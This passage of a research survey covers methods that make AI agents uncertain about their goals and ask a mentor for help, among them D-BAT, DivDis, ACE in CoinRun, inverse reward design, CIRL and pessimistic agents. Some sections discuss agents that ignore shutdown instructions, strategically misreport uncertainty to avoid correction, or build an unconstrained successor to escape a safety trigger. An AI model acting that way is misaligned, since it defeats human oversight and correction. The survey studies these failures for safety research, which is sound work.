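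Ensembles can also be too confident on unfamiliar images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of photographs, then tested them on photographs from another collection. The ensembles often gave one class a probability above 0.9.

Given these results, it is unsurprising that an ensemble trigger in CoinRun did no better than handing randomly chosen levels to the mentor. The classifiers were trained with supervised learning, on a cue the experimenters designed to be easy, so their agreement rates may not hold in reinforcement learning. But the classifiers do show that several models can agree almost perfectly on a wrong answer that the training data did not rule out.

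### Training models to disagree

If chance does not produce models with different goals, designers can train for difference directly. They train the models to match the labels on labelled data and to disagree with one another on unlabelled examples in which the cue appears without the intended feature, or the reverse.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several output heads that share their earlier layers. It minimizes

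Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i R(f_i)

*L* is the ordinary loss on labelled data. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions across the unlabelled examples, whereas the *I* in the ensemble formula concerns a single situation. Training lowers MI so that one head's predictions carry little information about another's. *R* keeps each head from giving the same label to every unlabelled example. The two λs are weights.

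Lee and colleagues aim for independence rather than simple opposition, because a classifier that reverses every answer of another may still use exactly the same feature. In their example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head can learn to recognize the animal and the other the background, and the two then disagree about a photograph of a cow in a desert. Because the heads also help to train the shared layers, the objective can in principle make the network keep a feature it would otherwise lose, which a trigger added to a finished CoinRun agent cannot do.

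Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, trains separate models one after another. The first, *h*₁, learns from the labelled data in the usual way. The next, *h*₂, minimizes its ordinary loss plus a weight α times a penalty for agreeing with *h*₁ on the unlabelled examples. For two possible labels, the penalty on an example is

A = −ln[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' probabilities. The expression in brackets is the probability that the models give different labels. If both give 0.98 to the same label, that probability is about 0.04 and the penalty is 3.24. If they give 0.98 to opposite labels, the penalty is 0.04.

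D-BAT greatly improved results in the tests with a perfect misleading cue:

| Misleading cue and intended feature | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test setting | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit; clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit; vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The other unlabelled images paired digits with different objects, such as frogs or cats instead of vehicles. These scores are for whichever of the two models did better on validation data, so they show that a good alternative existed, but not that D-BAT could identify it by itself.

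The ensembles were also less confident on the unfamiliar photographs, usually giving their chosen class a probability below 0.7. Their accuracy on familiar photographs was 91.2%, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

On the bird photographs, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Its heads all fit the training labels, so it needed outside information to choose between them. By default, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree, obtain labels for the top 16, and keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly. In the digit-and-vehicle test, one label was enough. A person can also choose without new labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head uses. For a cautious system, requesting one of these labels amounts to asking a mentor about a case where the answer is most informative.

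### The ACE agent's two rewards

Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE, looks for different reward functions that fit the training record, in place of different labels. ACE is proprietary, so their account describes the procedure around it more fully than the algorithm itself:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels and records which situations bring a reward.
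2. It explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, mostly moving right, and saves images from the first 50 time steps of each. It receives no reward information there.
3. ACE compares the new images with the record and produces two reward hypotheses. One turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at one image that scores highly under each hypothesis and picks the one that shows success.
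5. The agent trains for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

The resulting agent collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels, against 59.1% for the standard agent and 55.5% for the random rule. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent that skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two rewards, and it collected the coin in 65.4% of levels. Averaging works in CoinRun because the agent can often pursue both goals, but it would be a poor compromise if success at one goal undermined the other.

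The human's choice supplies one bit of information, which applies to every later level. A mentor who instead picks the action on 10% of steps, in 1,000 levels of 60 steps each, answers 6,000 questions without changing the agent's goal. When the uncertainty is about the goal, asking about the goal takes far less of the mentor's time than asking about actions.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the new reward, because the ACE agent also had extra practice on levels with moved coins. A fairer comparison would give another agent the same practice with the "reach the right-hand end" reward. The ACE agent's behaviour does suggest that its goal changed, since it turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. But this is one result in one game, and the agent used its hypotheses to choose a goal before the test, not to decide when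 to ask for help during it.

### The unlabelled examples have to contain the conflict

All these methods depend on examples from outside the training setting, since the hypotheses would agree on unlabelled levels where the coin is at the wall, as in training. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a simple version of their result, in which the best second model follows shape if the first follows colour. The proof requires the unlabelled data to contain the combinations of colour and shape that are missing from the training data.

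Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the misleading cue was right in the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when the cue was always wrong, and DivDis worked best when it was right half the time. Accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points away from these settings. Both methods fell to chance as the cue came close to always being right.

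Designers do not need to know the correct answers for the unlabelled examples, and D-BAT's results with frogs and cats suggest that the examples need not match the new setting exactly. But the examples must include the relevant conflict, and designers who already know what it is could score a few such examples instead. Diversification is most useful where unlabelled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive, as with medical images from a new hospital.

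An agent could also gather the examples itself after deployment, as the ACE agent did. Exploring 50 levels of CoinRun does no damage, but a coffee robot that had to work on 50 cluttered worktops before forming its hypotheses might break many vases. The existing approach of training models to disagree on supplied examples also requires a lot of computation, according to *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024).

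### Disagreement about the wrong things

Forcing models to differ can produce differences unrelated to the intended goal. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that this happens when distinguishing the unlabelled images from the training images is easier than learning another useful feature. A second model could then agree with the first on images that resemble the training data and disagree on all others. Such an ensemble would be a crude novelty detector, triggering a request for help at every new background.

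The models can also disagree too often. Suppose the coin and the wall call for different actions in 10% of the unlabelled situations. If D-BAT fully achieved its aim, its models would disagree in every unlabelled situation, and nine in ten of the resulting questions would be needless. If DivDis produced two independent heads, each choosing between two equally common actions, they would disagree in half of the situations, and at least four-fifths of the questions would be needless. In practice, the labelled data and the networks' own biases limit the disagreement, but both objectives still push towards too much of it.

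*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of ACE for classifiers that is designed to avoid this by setting a lower bound on how often the models disagree. With a bound of 10%, training finds the tenth of the unlabelled examples on which the models are already closest to disagreeing, and makes the models disagree confidently on only those examples.

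Averaged over six datasets, this version beat DivDis and D-BAT when the bound was correct and close to the true rate. With a bound of 50%, it did badly when the true rate was lower. The bound can be estimated by raising it until the loss on held-out data worsens, but Daniels and colleagues used the true answers to choose how much worse the loss had to get. They also acknowledge that their models can still disagree over unrelated features.

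ACE was also tested on a problem closer to supervising a capable AI system. A model learns from cases in which measurements of an outcome are always accurate, and must then judge cases in which tampering may have made a bad outcome look good. "The outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" agree in every training case. On one dataset, ACE separated real successes from faked ones almost as well as the best existing method, which looks for evidence of tampering. On the other dataset, it beat the baselines but not that method. Tampering produced false positives in about 10% of the unlabelled cases, so the data included cases where good measurements and good outcomes conflict.

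### When the intended goal is missing

A person can choose the right hypothesis only if training has found it, and Benoit and colleagues stress that no selection step can get around this limit. They also found that using more than two hypotheses did not meaningfully improve results, and that using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining instead of the best could lower accuracy by 20 points. Lee and colleagues had more success with twenty heads on a toy problem, where the heads together spanned the straight lines consistent with the training data. A neural network that plays a game has a far larger set of possible goals.

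Caution demands less of an ensemble than selection, which requires some member to have the intended goal. An ensemble can trigger a request for help without such a member, as long as one member disagrees with the others in the situation where acting would do harm. If the designers of a CoinRun agent wanted it to collect the coin without touching a certain platform, an ensemble of a coin-seeker and a wall-seeker might still disagree near that platform and bring in a mentor who knew the rule.

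The protection fails when all the hypotheses omit the same thing. Suppose a coffee robot has two hypotheses about its goal, that it should fill any cup or only white cups. If the shortest route to a white cup passes through a vase, both hypotheses assign that route high probability. Their mutual information is therefore close to zero, although neither accounts for the vase. Having a person compare two images of filled cups would not make the robot less likely to break the vase, because the person would be choosing between two wrong hypotheses.

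## Agents built to stay uncertain about the goal

An ensemble contains only the goals that its training runs produce. Designers can instead specify a large class of possible goals and give each a prior probability. The agent then updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule and takes all the goals into account when it plans. Because it never settles on one goal, it can be unsure what its designers want even in situations where it can carry out every action easily.

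### A reward function as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) note that designers write reward functions with particular situations in mind. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't anticipate lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through it. Their robot instead treats the function as evidence about what Alice wants, taking into account the environment she wrote it for.

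The reward for a path ξ is *w*·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts features such as the grass squares crossed and *w* gives each feature a weight. Let *w̃* be the weights Alice wrote, and φ̃ the average feature counts that a robot following *w̃* would collect in her training world. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour there by her true standards. The posterior over her true weights is then

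P(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w*) exp(β *w*·φ̃) / Z(*w*)

Here β measures how good a designer Alice is, and Z(*w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that, for this calculation, the robot must know which reward functions were available to her and how a reward function turns into behaviour.

The training world has no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(*w*). If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the robot remains exactly as unsure about it as at the start.

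Uncertainty of this kind has no effect until the planner uses it. Maximizing expected reward over the posterior is the same as planning with the average weights, which throws the uncertainty away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the path whose worst-case reward is highest:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_w *w*·φ(ξ)

The worst case depends on what counts as zero, because rewards are only meaningful relative to one another. The choice of zero point therefore determines what the robot falls back on when it is uncertain. If the starting state counts as zero for every *w*, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average features from training count as zero, the robot tries to reproduce familiar behaviour, and this choice did best in preliminary tests.

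"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps had no lava, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots using inverse reward design avoided the lava far more reliably than robots that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. It still avoided the lava when the designer's reward was a linear function of those numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it labelled some lava squares as target.

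### The coin and the wall again

For CoinRun, we can give each path two features, one for taking the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. In ordinary levels a successful path has both and a failed path has neither, so the exponential and Z(*w*) depend only on the sum of the two weights. That sum is the same for "reward the coin", with weights (1, 0), and "reward the wall", with weights (0, 1), so training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities from the prior.

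This holds even if the designers explicitly wrote "reward the coin", because "reward the wall" would have led to the same behaviour in training. The method discounts a correct instruction as heavily as a mistaken one. In CoinRun the reward was correct, so an agent that could plan directly with it would not need to be uncertain. Uncertainty is useful when nobody can tell in advance whether the written reward will still be right in a new setting.

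Suppose the two hypotheses have equal probability, the coin lies in the middle of the level, success is worth 1, and asking a mentor which goal is right carries a burden of 0.1:

| Plan | Reward if the goal is the coin | Reward if the goal is the wall | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin, which ends the level | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Run to the wall and stay there | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
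| Touch the wall, then go back for the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The agent should touch the wall and then go back. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw a similar result when two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about some squares in testing, and the robot went to the target that both recognized. If touching the wall is fatal, the third plan is unavailable and asking becomes the best choice by either criterion. If there is also no mentor, the first two plans tie, and the worst case is no better than standing still.

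The calculation is easy because the two features were given in advance. It also requires an agent that plans with explicit features, which an ordinary CoinRun agent does not do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a worst-case planner also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect that it would be better to use the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions.

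### Why doubt makes correction worth accepting

An agent that is uncertain about the goal has a reason to listen to people, because their instructions carry information about it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines how reliable this reason is. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) models a human and a machine that share the human's reward, which only the human knows. Earlier work had shown that such a machine will accept redirection, and even shutdown, without being explicitly programmed to.

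In Carey's game, the human's preferences depend on a hidden number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A bold action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is always worth 1. Without advice, the bold action is worth −24 on average, so the agent takes the safe one. If a reliable human recommends the bold action, θ is almost certainly 0 and the agent does better by following the advice. The agent also has no incentive to override a recommendation to take the safe action.

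Suppose a programmer makes a sign error, so that the agent computes the value of the bold action as 2 + 52θ. The action then appears to be worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1. The agent is as uncertain about θ as before and can learn it perfectly from the human's instructions, but no value of θ would change its choice. Carey gives this error a 10% chance. The error coincides with θ = 1 5% of the time, and this case contributes −2.5 to the expected result, which outweighs everything the human can gain in the other cases. Adding an instruction to shut down does not help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey.

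Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble. Suppose the human gives the wrong instruction one time in 200. An instruction to play safe then multiplies the odds that θ = 1 by 199. The agent prefers the bold action whenever the probability that θ = 1 is below 1/52, so it will take that action despite the instruction if its prior probability that θ = 1 was below about one in 10,000. If the prior was one in a million, a second independent instruction to play safe would be enough to change the agent's choice, assuming it has not already acted. No number of instructions would be enough if the prior was zero.

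Hard-coding obedience to a shutdown command makes the expected result positive again (0.9 in Carey's game), but only if the agent cannot avoid the states in which the command works. A faulty agent may avoid them because it expects more reward by doing so. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even when the prior and the reward function contain errors.

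An accurate prior and an obedient agent are still not enough if the human's behaviour fits more than one goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when one action is optimal under two goals, an assistant that sees the human take it cannot become certain which goal is right, even if the human never errs. In an ordinary CoinRun level, the coin is at the right-hand wall, so a mentor who runs right leaves the probabilities of the two goals, coin and wall, at 1/2 each. If two routes to the wall are equally quick and the coin lies on the upper one, a coin-seeker must go up, while a wall-seeker goes up half the time, so seeing the mentor go up raises the probability of the coin from 1/2 to 2/3. The assistant would learn much more by asking a question about a case where the goals conflict.

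### Pessimism about possible worlds

The reward posterior protects against goals that designers can express as weights on features. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent meant to protect against failures that nobody has described. The agent keeps probabilities over world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far.

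1. It collects world-models in order of posterior probability until they cover more than a fraction β of the total.
2. It rates each plan by its lowest expected reward across those models and picks the plan with the highest rating.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates what the mentor would earn.
4. If that estimate beats its own plan's rating by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a rating of zero, it lets the mentor choose the action.

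The safety proof relies on a hypothesis that the agent cannot rule out. For any event *E* that has never happened, the hypothesis is a copy of the true world that behaves identently until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. Observations made before *E* cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so the ratio of their probabilities, *c*_E, stays constant until *E* happens. As long as the copy is among the models the agent considers, the agent rates any plan that causes *E* at zero, so it picks something else or defers.

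Let *w* be the prior probability of the true world. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c*_E *w*)

the agent never causes *E* for the first time, though the mentor may. If *w* is 0.001 and *c*_E is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

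Ambiguity in the training record let a proxy goal survive in CoinRun, but here it protects the designers, because the agent keeps considering a hypothesis that predicts a very bad outcome. Let *E* be "the agent reaches the wall and leaves a coin behind". If *E* has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will avoid causing it. But taking a coin in the middle of a level is equally unprecedented, and so is standing still beside one. The agent is therefore likely to find every plan unacceptable and call the mentor, which is the right response.

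An agent can respect precedent and still behave differently from the mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent will choose heads noticeably more than half the time at any level of pessimism. An observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices are biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor acted alone. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the theorem implies that a toss by the mentor will usually be what brings the observer to 99%, after the agent's choices have supplied most of the evidence. A mentor who never causes a disaster from ordinary situations might still cause one from a situation the agent has created.

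The agent is a mathematical ideal. Its class of models can contain every computable model to be sure of including the true world, but then the posterior can't be computed. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as tractable only for very simple model classes.

### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) simplify the design and prove stronger results. Their agent maximizes expected reward in the ordinary way, but it considers rewards as low as −*L* possible, even though the true rewards all lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. The mentor takes over whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below.

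If the agent gives probability *p* to receiving −*L* from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*. With *L* = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to make the agent call the mentor. The probability jumps when something simple to describe happens for the first time, because a short program can describe a world in which rewards collapse at exactly that moment. Simplicity plays the role here that distance played in the guarantees for agents that ask when a situation is unfamiliar. For example, "the coin is not at the wall" is a short description even if moving the coin changes only a few pixels.

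Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on only about *T* to the power 2/3 of the first *T* steps. This guarantee requires the agent to hand over to a mentor at random times that become steadily rarer. They also prove that, for any event a program can recognize, a large enough *L* ensures that the agent's own planner never causes the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the program's length doubles both the *L* required and their upper limit on how many steps the safety trigger will hand to the mentor, so protection against complicated disasters may require handing over many more steps.

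Both proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that nobody can compute their agent exactly and that it cannot tell a good novelty from a bad one. The agent may also be unable to achieve things its mentors cannot. Ebtekar and Cohen propose building approximations with neural networks but have not yet tested any. Like the pessimistic agent, their agent receives rewards throughout its life, whereas the CoinRun agent stopped learning from reward when training ended.

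### Asking when plausible policies disagree

An agent can do without rewards if it only has to imitate. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, keep probabilities over policies that the mentor might be following, and update them each time the mentor chooses an action. The rule for asking has three parts:

1. Rank the policies by posterior weight. Keep a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it.
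2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it, and take the action with that probability.
3. The lowest probabilities may add up to less than one. Ask the mentor with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose there are two policies, one that seeks the coin and one that seeks the wall, with a weight of 0.5 each, and let α be 0.01. Both policies stay in. The table gives probabilities for two available actions, such as going right and going back:

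| Situation | Coin policy | Wall policy | Lowest | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0 |
| The coin lies behind the agent | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Two routes serve both goals equally well | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The agent asks where the goals conflict and nowhere else. An entropy trigger would do the opposite in the last two rows.

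When the mentor answers "back", the weights become 0.98 for the coin policy and 0.02 for the wall policy. The wall policy is still above the threshold, so the agent asks again with probability 0.96. After a second such answer, the wall policy's weight falls to about 0.0004, so the agent drops it and seeks coins without asking. A smaller α makes the agent more careful but means it needs more answers from the mentor. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the value Cohen and colleagues used in their toy example, it would need nine.

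In the toy example, a travel agent sends restaurant requirements for three fussy clients, any of whom will quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers about half a million possible policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the mentor about 487 times per run, or on 1.5% of steps, and no client quit. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of querying goes to zero, and that an event that would be unlikely with the mentor in charge throughout stays unlikely, within a bound they calculate, with the imitator in charge. Their proofs require no resets or restrictions on the environment, but they assume that the mentor's policy is one of the candidates.

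The mentor's policy also has to start with enough weight. Suppose the coin policy begins at 0.001 and the wall policy at 0.999, with α still at 0.01. The agent drops the coin policy at once, never asks for help, and runs past the coin with probability 0.98. Because it learns only from steps on which the mentor acts, it never corrects this mistake. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the mentor's policy. Designers do not know which policy that is, so they have to estimate the weight.

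### Bounding the probability of harm

The uncertainty can also be represented outside the agent, in a separate system that vets its actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from a proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The paper compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data, where one unknown member is right. A majority vote is unsafe if that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as that member's.

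Some theories are more plausible than others, so the choice among them should not depend only on how much harm they predict. For data drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues choose the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. They prove that, after enough data, the probability of harm predicted by this cautious theory is at least as high as the true probability.

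The proof assumes that no two theories predict the same distribution of data, and an ambiguous goal violates this assumption. Suppose a coffee robot's data came only from clear worktops, and two theories about moving a vase fit this data equally well. The first has probability 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.05. The second has probability 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.3. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by its predicted harm and uses the theory with the larger product. The products are 0.045 and 0.03, so it uses the first theory and reports a risk of 5%. If the second theory is true, the actual risk is six times higher, and more data from clear worktops will not correct the estimate.

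Their second kind of bound does not assume independent data and handles this case better. The guardrail takes the highest prediction of harm among all theories whose weight is above roughly α. Here both theories qualify, so it reports a 30% probability of harm. The bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, the guardrail must include every theory with at least one hundred-thousandth of the weight. If even one of those theories wrongly predicts harm from many actions, the guardrail will block many harmless ones.

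Bengio and colleagues present these results as steps towards a guardrail. They leave open how to generate data that carry information about harm, and how to approximate the posterior well enough.

### What happens when the right hypothesis is missing

The guarantees for the pessimistic agent, the imitator and the guardrail rest on the same mathematical result. If the data come from one of the hypotheses, that hypothesis can lose weight by chance, but the probability that its weight ever falls to 1/*c* of its prior value is at most 1/*c*. For example, a true hypothesis that starts at 0.001 has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 0.00001. A system that considers every hypothesis above that level therefore has at least a 99% chance of never discarding the true one.

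The argument does not cover hypotheses that were never in the agent's class. Bayes' rule still produces probabilities that add up to one, and more data usually concentrate them on fewer hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the posterior then concentrates on whichever theories come closest to the true distribution. If a CoinRun agent's hypotheses are all of the form "reach position *x*", ordinary levels will push the probability of the right-hand end towards 1. Every measure of the agent's uncertainty about the goal will fall towards zero, although the intended goal was never a candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that, with their own method, if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no reward function in its class would come close to the true one.

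A hypothesis class that contains every computable hypothesis avoids this problem, but nobody can run an agent that uses it. A practical agent has to approximate the posterior, probably with a neural network, and the approximation can lose the right hypothesis even when the exact posterior would keep it.

A planner can miss a danger because it samples only some of the possible reward functions. If 2% of the posterior penalizes lava, a planner that draws 50 reward functions has a 36% chance of drawing none that do, and it will then ignore lava when it computes the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met a mild version of this problem. They found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than over a whole path, because no single sampled function then has to score every kind of terrain correctly.

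A network may also lack the features needed to represent the hypothesis. The CoinRun agent whose features seemed to contain nothing about the coin could not have represented "reward the coin", whatever probabilities someone attached to its output. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how this might develop in a system that modifies itself. As the system optimizes a narrow measure of performance, it prunes distinctions that look redundant, including some that it needs to represent concepts such as consent or harm. It then treats human corrections about those concepts as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper illustrates the idea with experiments but does not claim to have validated it in deployed systems. If the paper is right, asking for help also stops working, because the system cannot generalize from the mentor's answer.

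### Where the hypotheses and their weights come from

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove by counting that even a good learner cannot work out the right prior from experience alone. Suppose an unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it gives 0 for 0, but of all the functions that fit the three observations, exactly as many give 9, or any other value in the range, as give 0. Past success with simple guesses does not help, because the same counting argument applies to the step from past problems to the next one.

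Ebtekar and colleagues propose weighting hypotheses by the length of the shortest program that produces them, where the program may use all available background information. They prove that no other predictor can do much better than one that does this, unless the other predictor's code already contains extra information about the data. The ideal predictor is not computable. They argue from preliminary evidence that large neural networks approximate it, but they do not prove this.

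Even the ideal predictor would not guarantee caution. A bound of this kind limits the total error of its predictions over time. If the mixture gives the coin hypothesis a weight of 1/1000, not knowing the truth adds at most about 10 bits of loss in total. In the first level with a moved coin, however, the mixture puts a probability of 0.999 on the wall. It would learn quickly from the missing reward, but that would not help if the first mistake were irreparable. The pessimistic designs are safer because they take the coin hypothesis into account despite its probability of 0.001.

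In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose that designers replace a single goal with a large collection of requirements, each with its own measure of loss, range of situations and acceptable limit. A self-driving car might have one requirement for staying close to human driving on ordinary roads and another for avoiding rare hazards, and exceeding the first would not make up for failing the second. The question is then whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets others from the same source.

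Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mainly prove how much testing it takes to estimate the gap between training requirements and the whole population. Their simplest method needs 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples in all to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. They also give a method that, under stated assumptions, combines trained models to satisfy the training requirements. Which requirements capture the designers' intentions and when learning will extend to unseen ones remain open questions.

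Goal misgeneralization falls into that gap. If only one requirement in 10,000 puts the coin anywhere but at the wall, 3,506 fresh draws have a 70% chance of including no such requirements. Including one would hardly change the average. The proposal lets designers specify more of what they want, but it does not make the system uncertain about what they left out.

### Would a capable agent ask anyway?

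On an optimistic view, sufficiently capable agents will not need a special design. An agent able to do science must notice when its data fit two hypotheses and find a way to tell them apart. If it came across a coin in the middle of a level, it would see that "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" explain its past rewards equally well, and would try both or ask somebody. An agent not capable enough to notice this could not do much damage, unless someone put it in charge of something dangerous.

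Greater capability probably helps an agent think of the right hypothesis, which is one of the things the guarantees require. For the argument to hold, the agent must also care which hypothesis is right. An agent whose learned goal is to reach the wall might understand that its designers wanted the coin, just as people understand that evolution did not design them to use contraception. The designers' intention would have no bearing on what that agent does next. The optimistic view is much more plausible for an agent that already treats the intended goal as something to find out. Even then, trying both goals could cause the damage that caution is meant to prevent.

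Asking for help may even work against an agent's goal if that goal is settled. Suppose a wall-seeking agent values reaching the wall at 1 and expects that, if it asks, the mentor will send it to the coin with probability 0.9, ending the level before it reaches the wall. Asking is then worth 0.1 to the agent, and not asking is worth 1. If the trigger depends on the uncertainty the agent reports, the agent does best to report none.

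Plaut accepts this objection. He thinks a misaligned agent would probably "strategically misreport uncertainty and avoid asking for help". But he wants caution to be part of the training that makes a system aligned, rather than a monitor for catching misaligned systems after deployment. That training may itself continue after deployment. An agent built from the beginning to be uncertain about its true objective has an incentive to ask, because the answer helps it do what it is trying to do.

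The reply is consistent, but it limits the method considerably. Caution of this kind cannot correct a system that has already learned the wrong goal, so the system has to be uncertain before it settles on any goal. Plaut's example is his theoretical work on agents that learn from a mentor from their first step, in which the algorithm specifies when to ask. A neural network trained to ask would instead have to learn when to ask, and could misgeneralize that too, as Gopher did when it needlessly asked "What's 6?" It could just as easily learn to ask only in situations like those where training rewarded it for asking.

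The signal can also fail without deceit. The CoinRun agent was not concealing anything, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong with it.

Strategic misreporting is harder if the agent does not control the trigger. The spot checks in the mentor-based guarantees and the random handovers in Ebtekar and Cohen's design happen regardless of what the agent reports. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their safety trigger to be more robust than an external shutdown button, because it depends on the agent's own estimate of value and the planner chooses actions as if no mentor would ever take over. But they warn that the agent might get around the trigger by building a successor without these constraints, and a mentor who then takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

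## Signals from missing rewards, internal features and tests before deployment

A CoinRun agent's network outputs an estimate of future reward as well as action probabilities. If that estimate is high when the character reaches the right-hand wall and no reward follows, the shortfall is evidence of a problem, even if the network assigned high probability to the agent's actions on the way there.

### Prediction error as a trigger

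PPO trains an agent that has two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its current policy. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, write the value as

V(s) = E[Σ_t γ^t r_t]

where *r_t* is the reward *t* steps later and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's estimates and targets computed from the rewards that followed.

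If the critic is accurate, its estimate for one state should on average equal the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The gap between them is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A negative error means things went worse than the critic predicted. *DeepADMR* (2023), a paper on detecting anomalies in mobile network routing, computes this error at run time and treats a large error as a sign of surprise. A cautious agent could ask for help whenever the error fell below a negative threshold.

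The error from a single step can be a very weak signal. Suppose the critic's estimate at the right-hand wall is 9.9, whether or not a coin is there, and γ is 0.999, as it was for Langosco and colleagues. If the character waits at the wall without a reward, the error is only −0.0099 per step, because the critic keeps predicting that the reward is about to arrive. The shortfall grows slowly when estimates further apart are compared, reaching 0.94 over 100 steps and 3.9 over 500.

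Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is Robotic*, use a reward that makes delays easier to detect. Every step before success earns −1 and there is no discounting, so the value is minus the number of steps an expert would still need. After *k* steps, the robot should be *k* steps closer to success. The trigger fires if

V(s_{t−k}) > V(s_t) − k

If the value function estimated one remaining step for 50 steps in a row, the shortfall would be 50. A test based on this shortfall resembles the time limit that random asking provides in CoinRun, but a long task does not trigger it as long as the robot is making progress. Comparing against an older estimate also helps when a mistake leads the robot somewhere unfamiliar. Its current estimate may be unreliable there, but it made the older one while its situation was still familiar.

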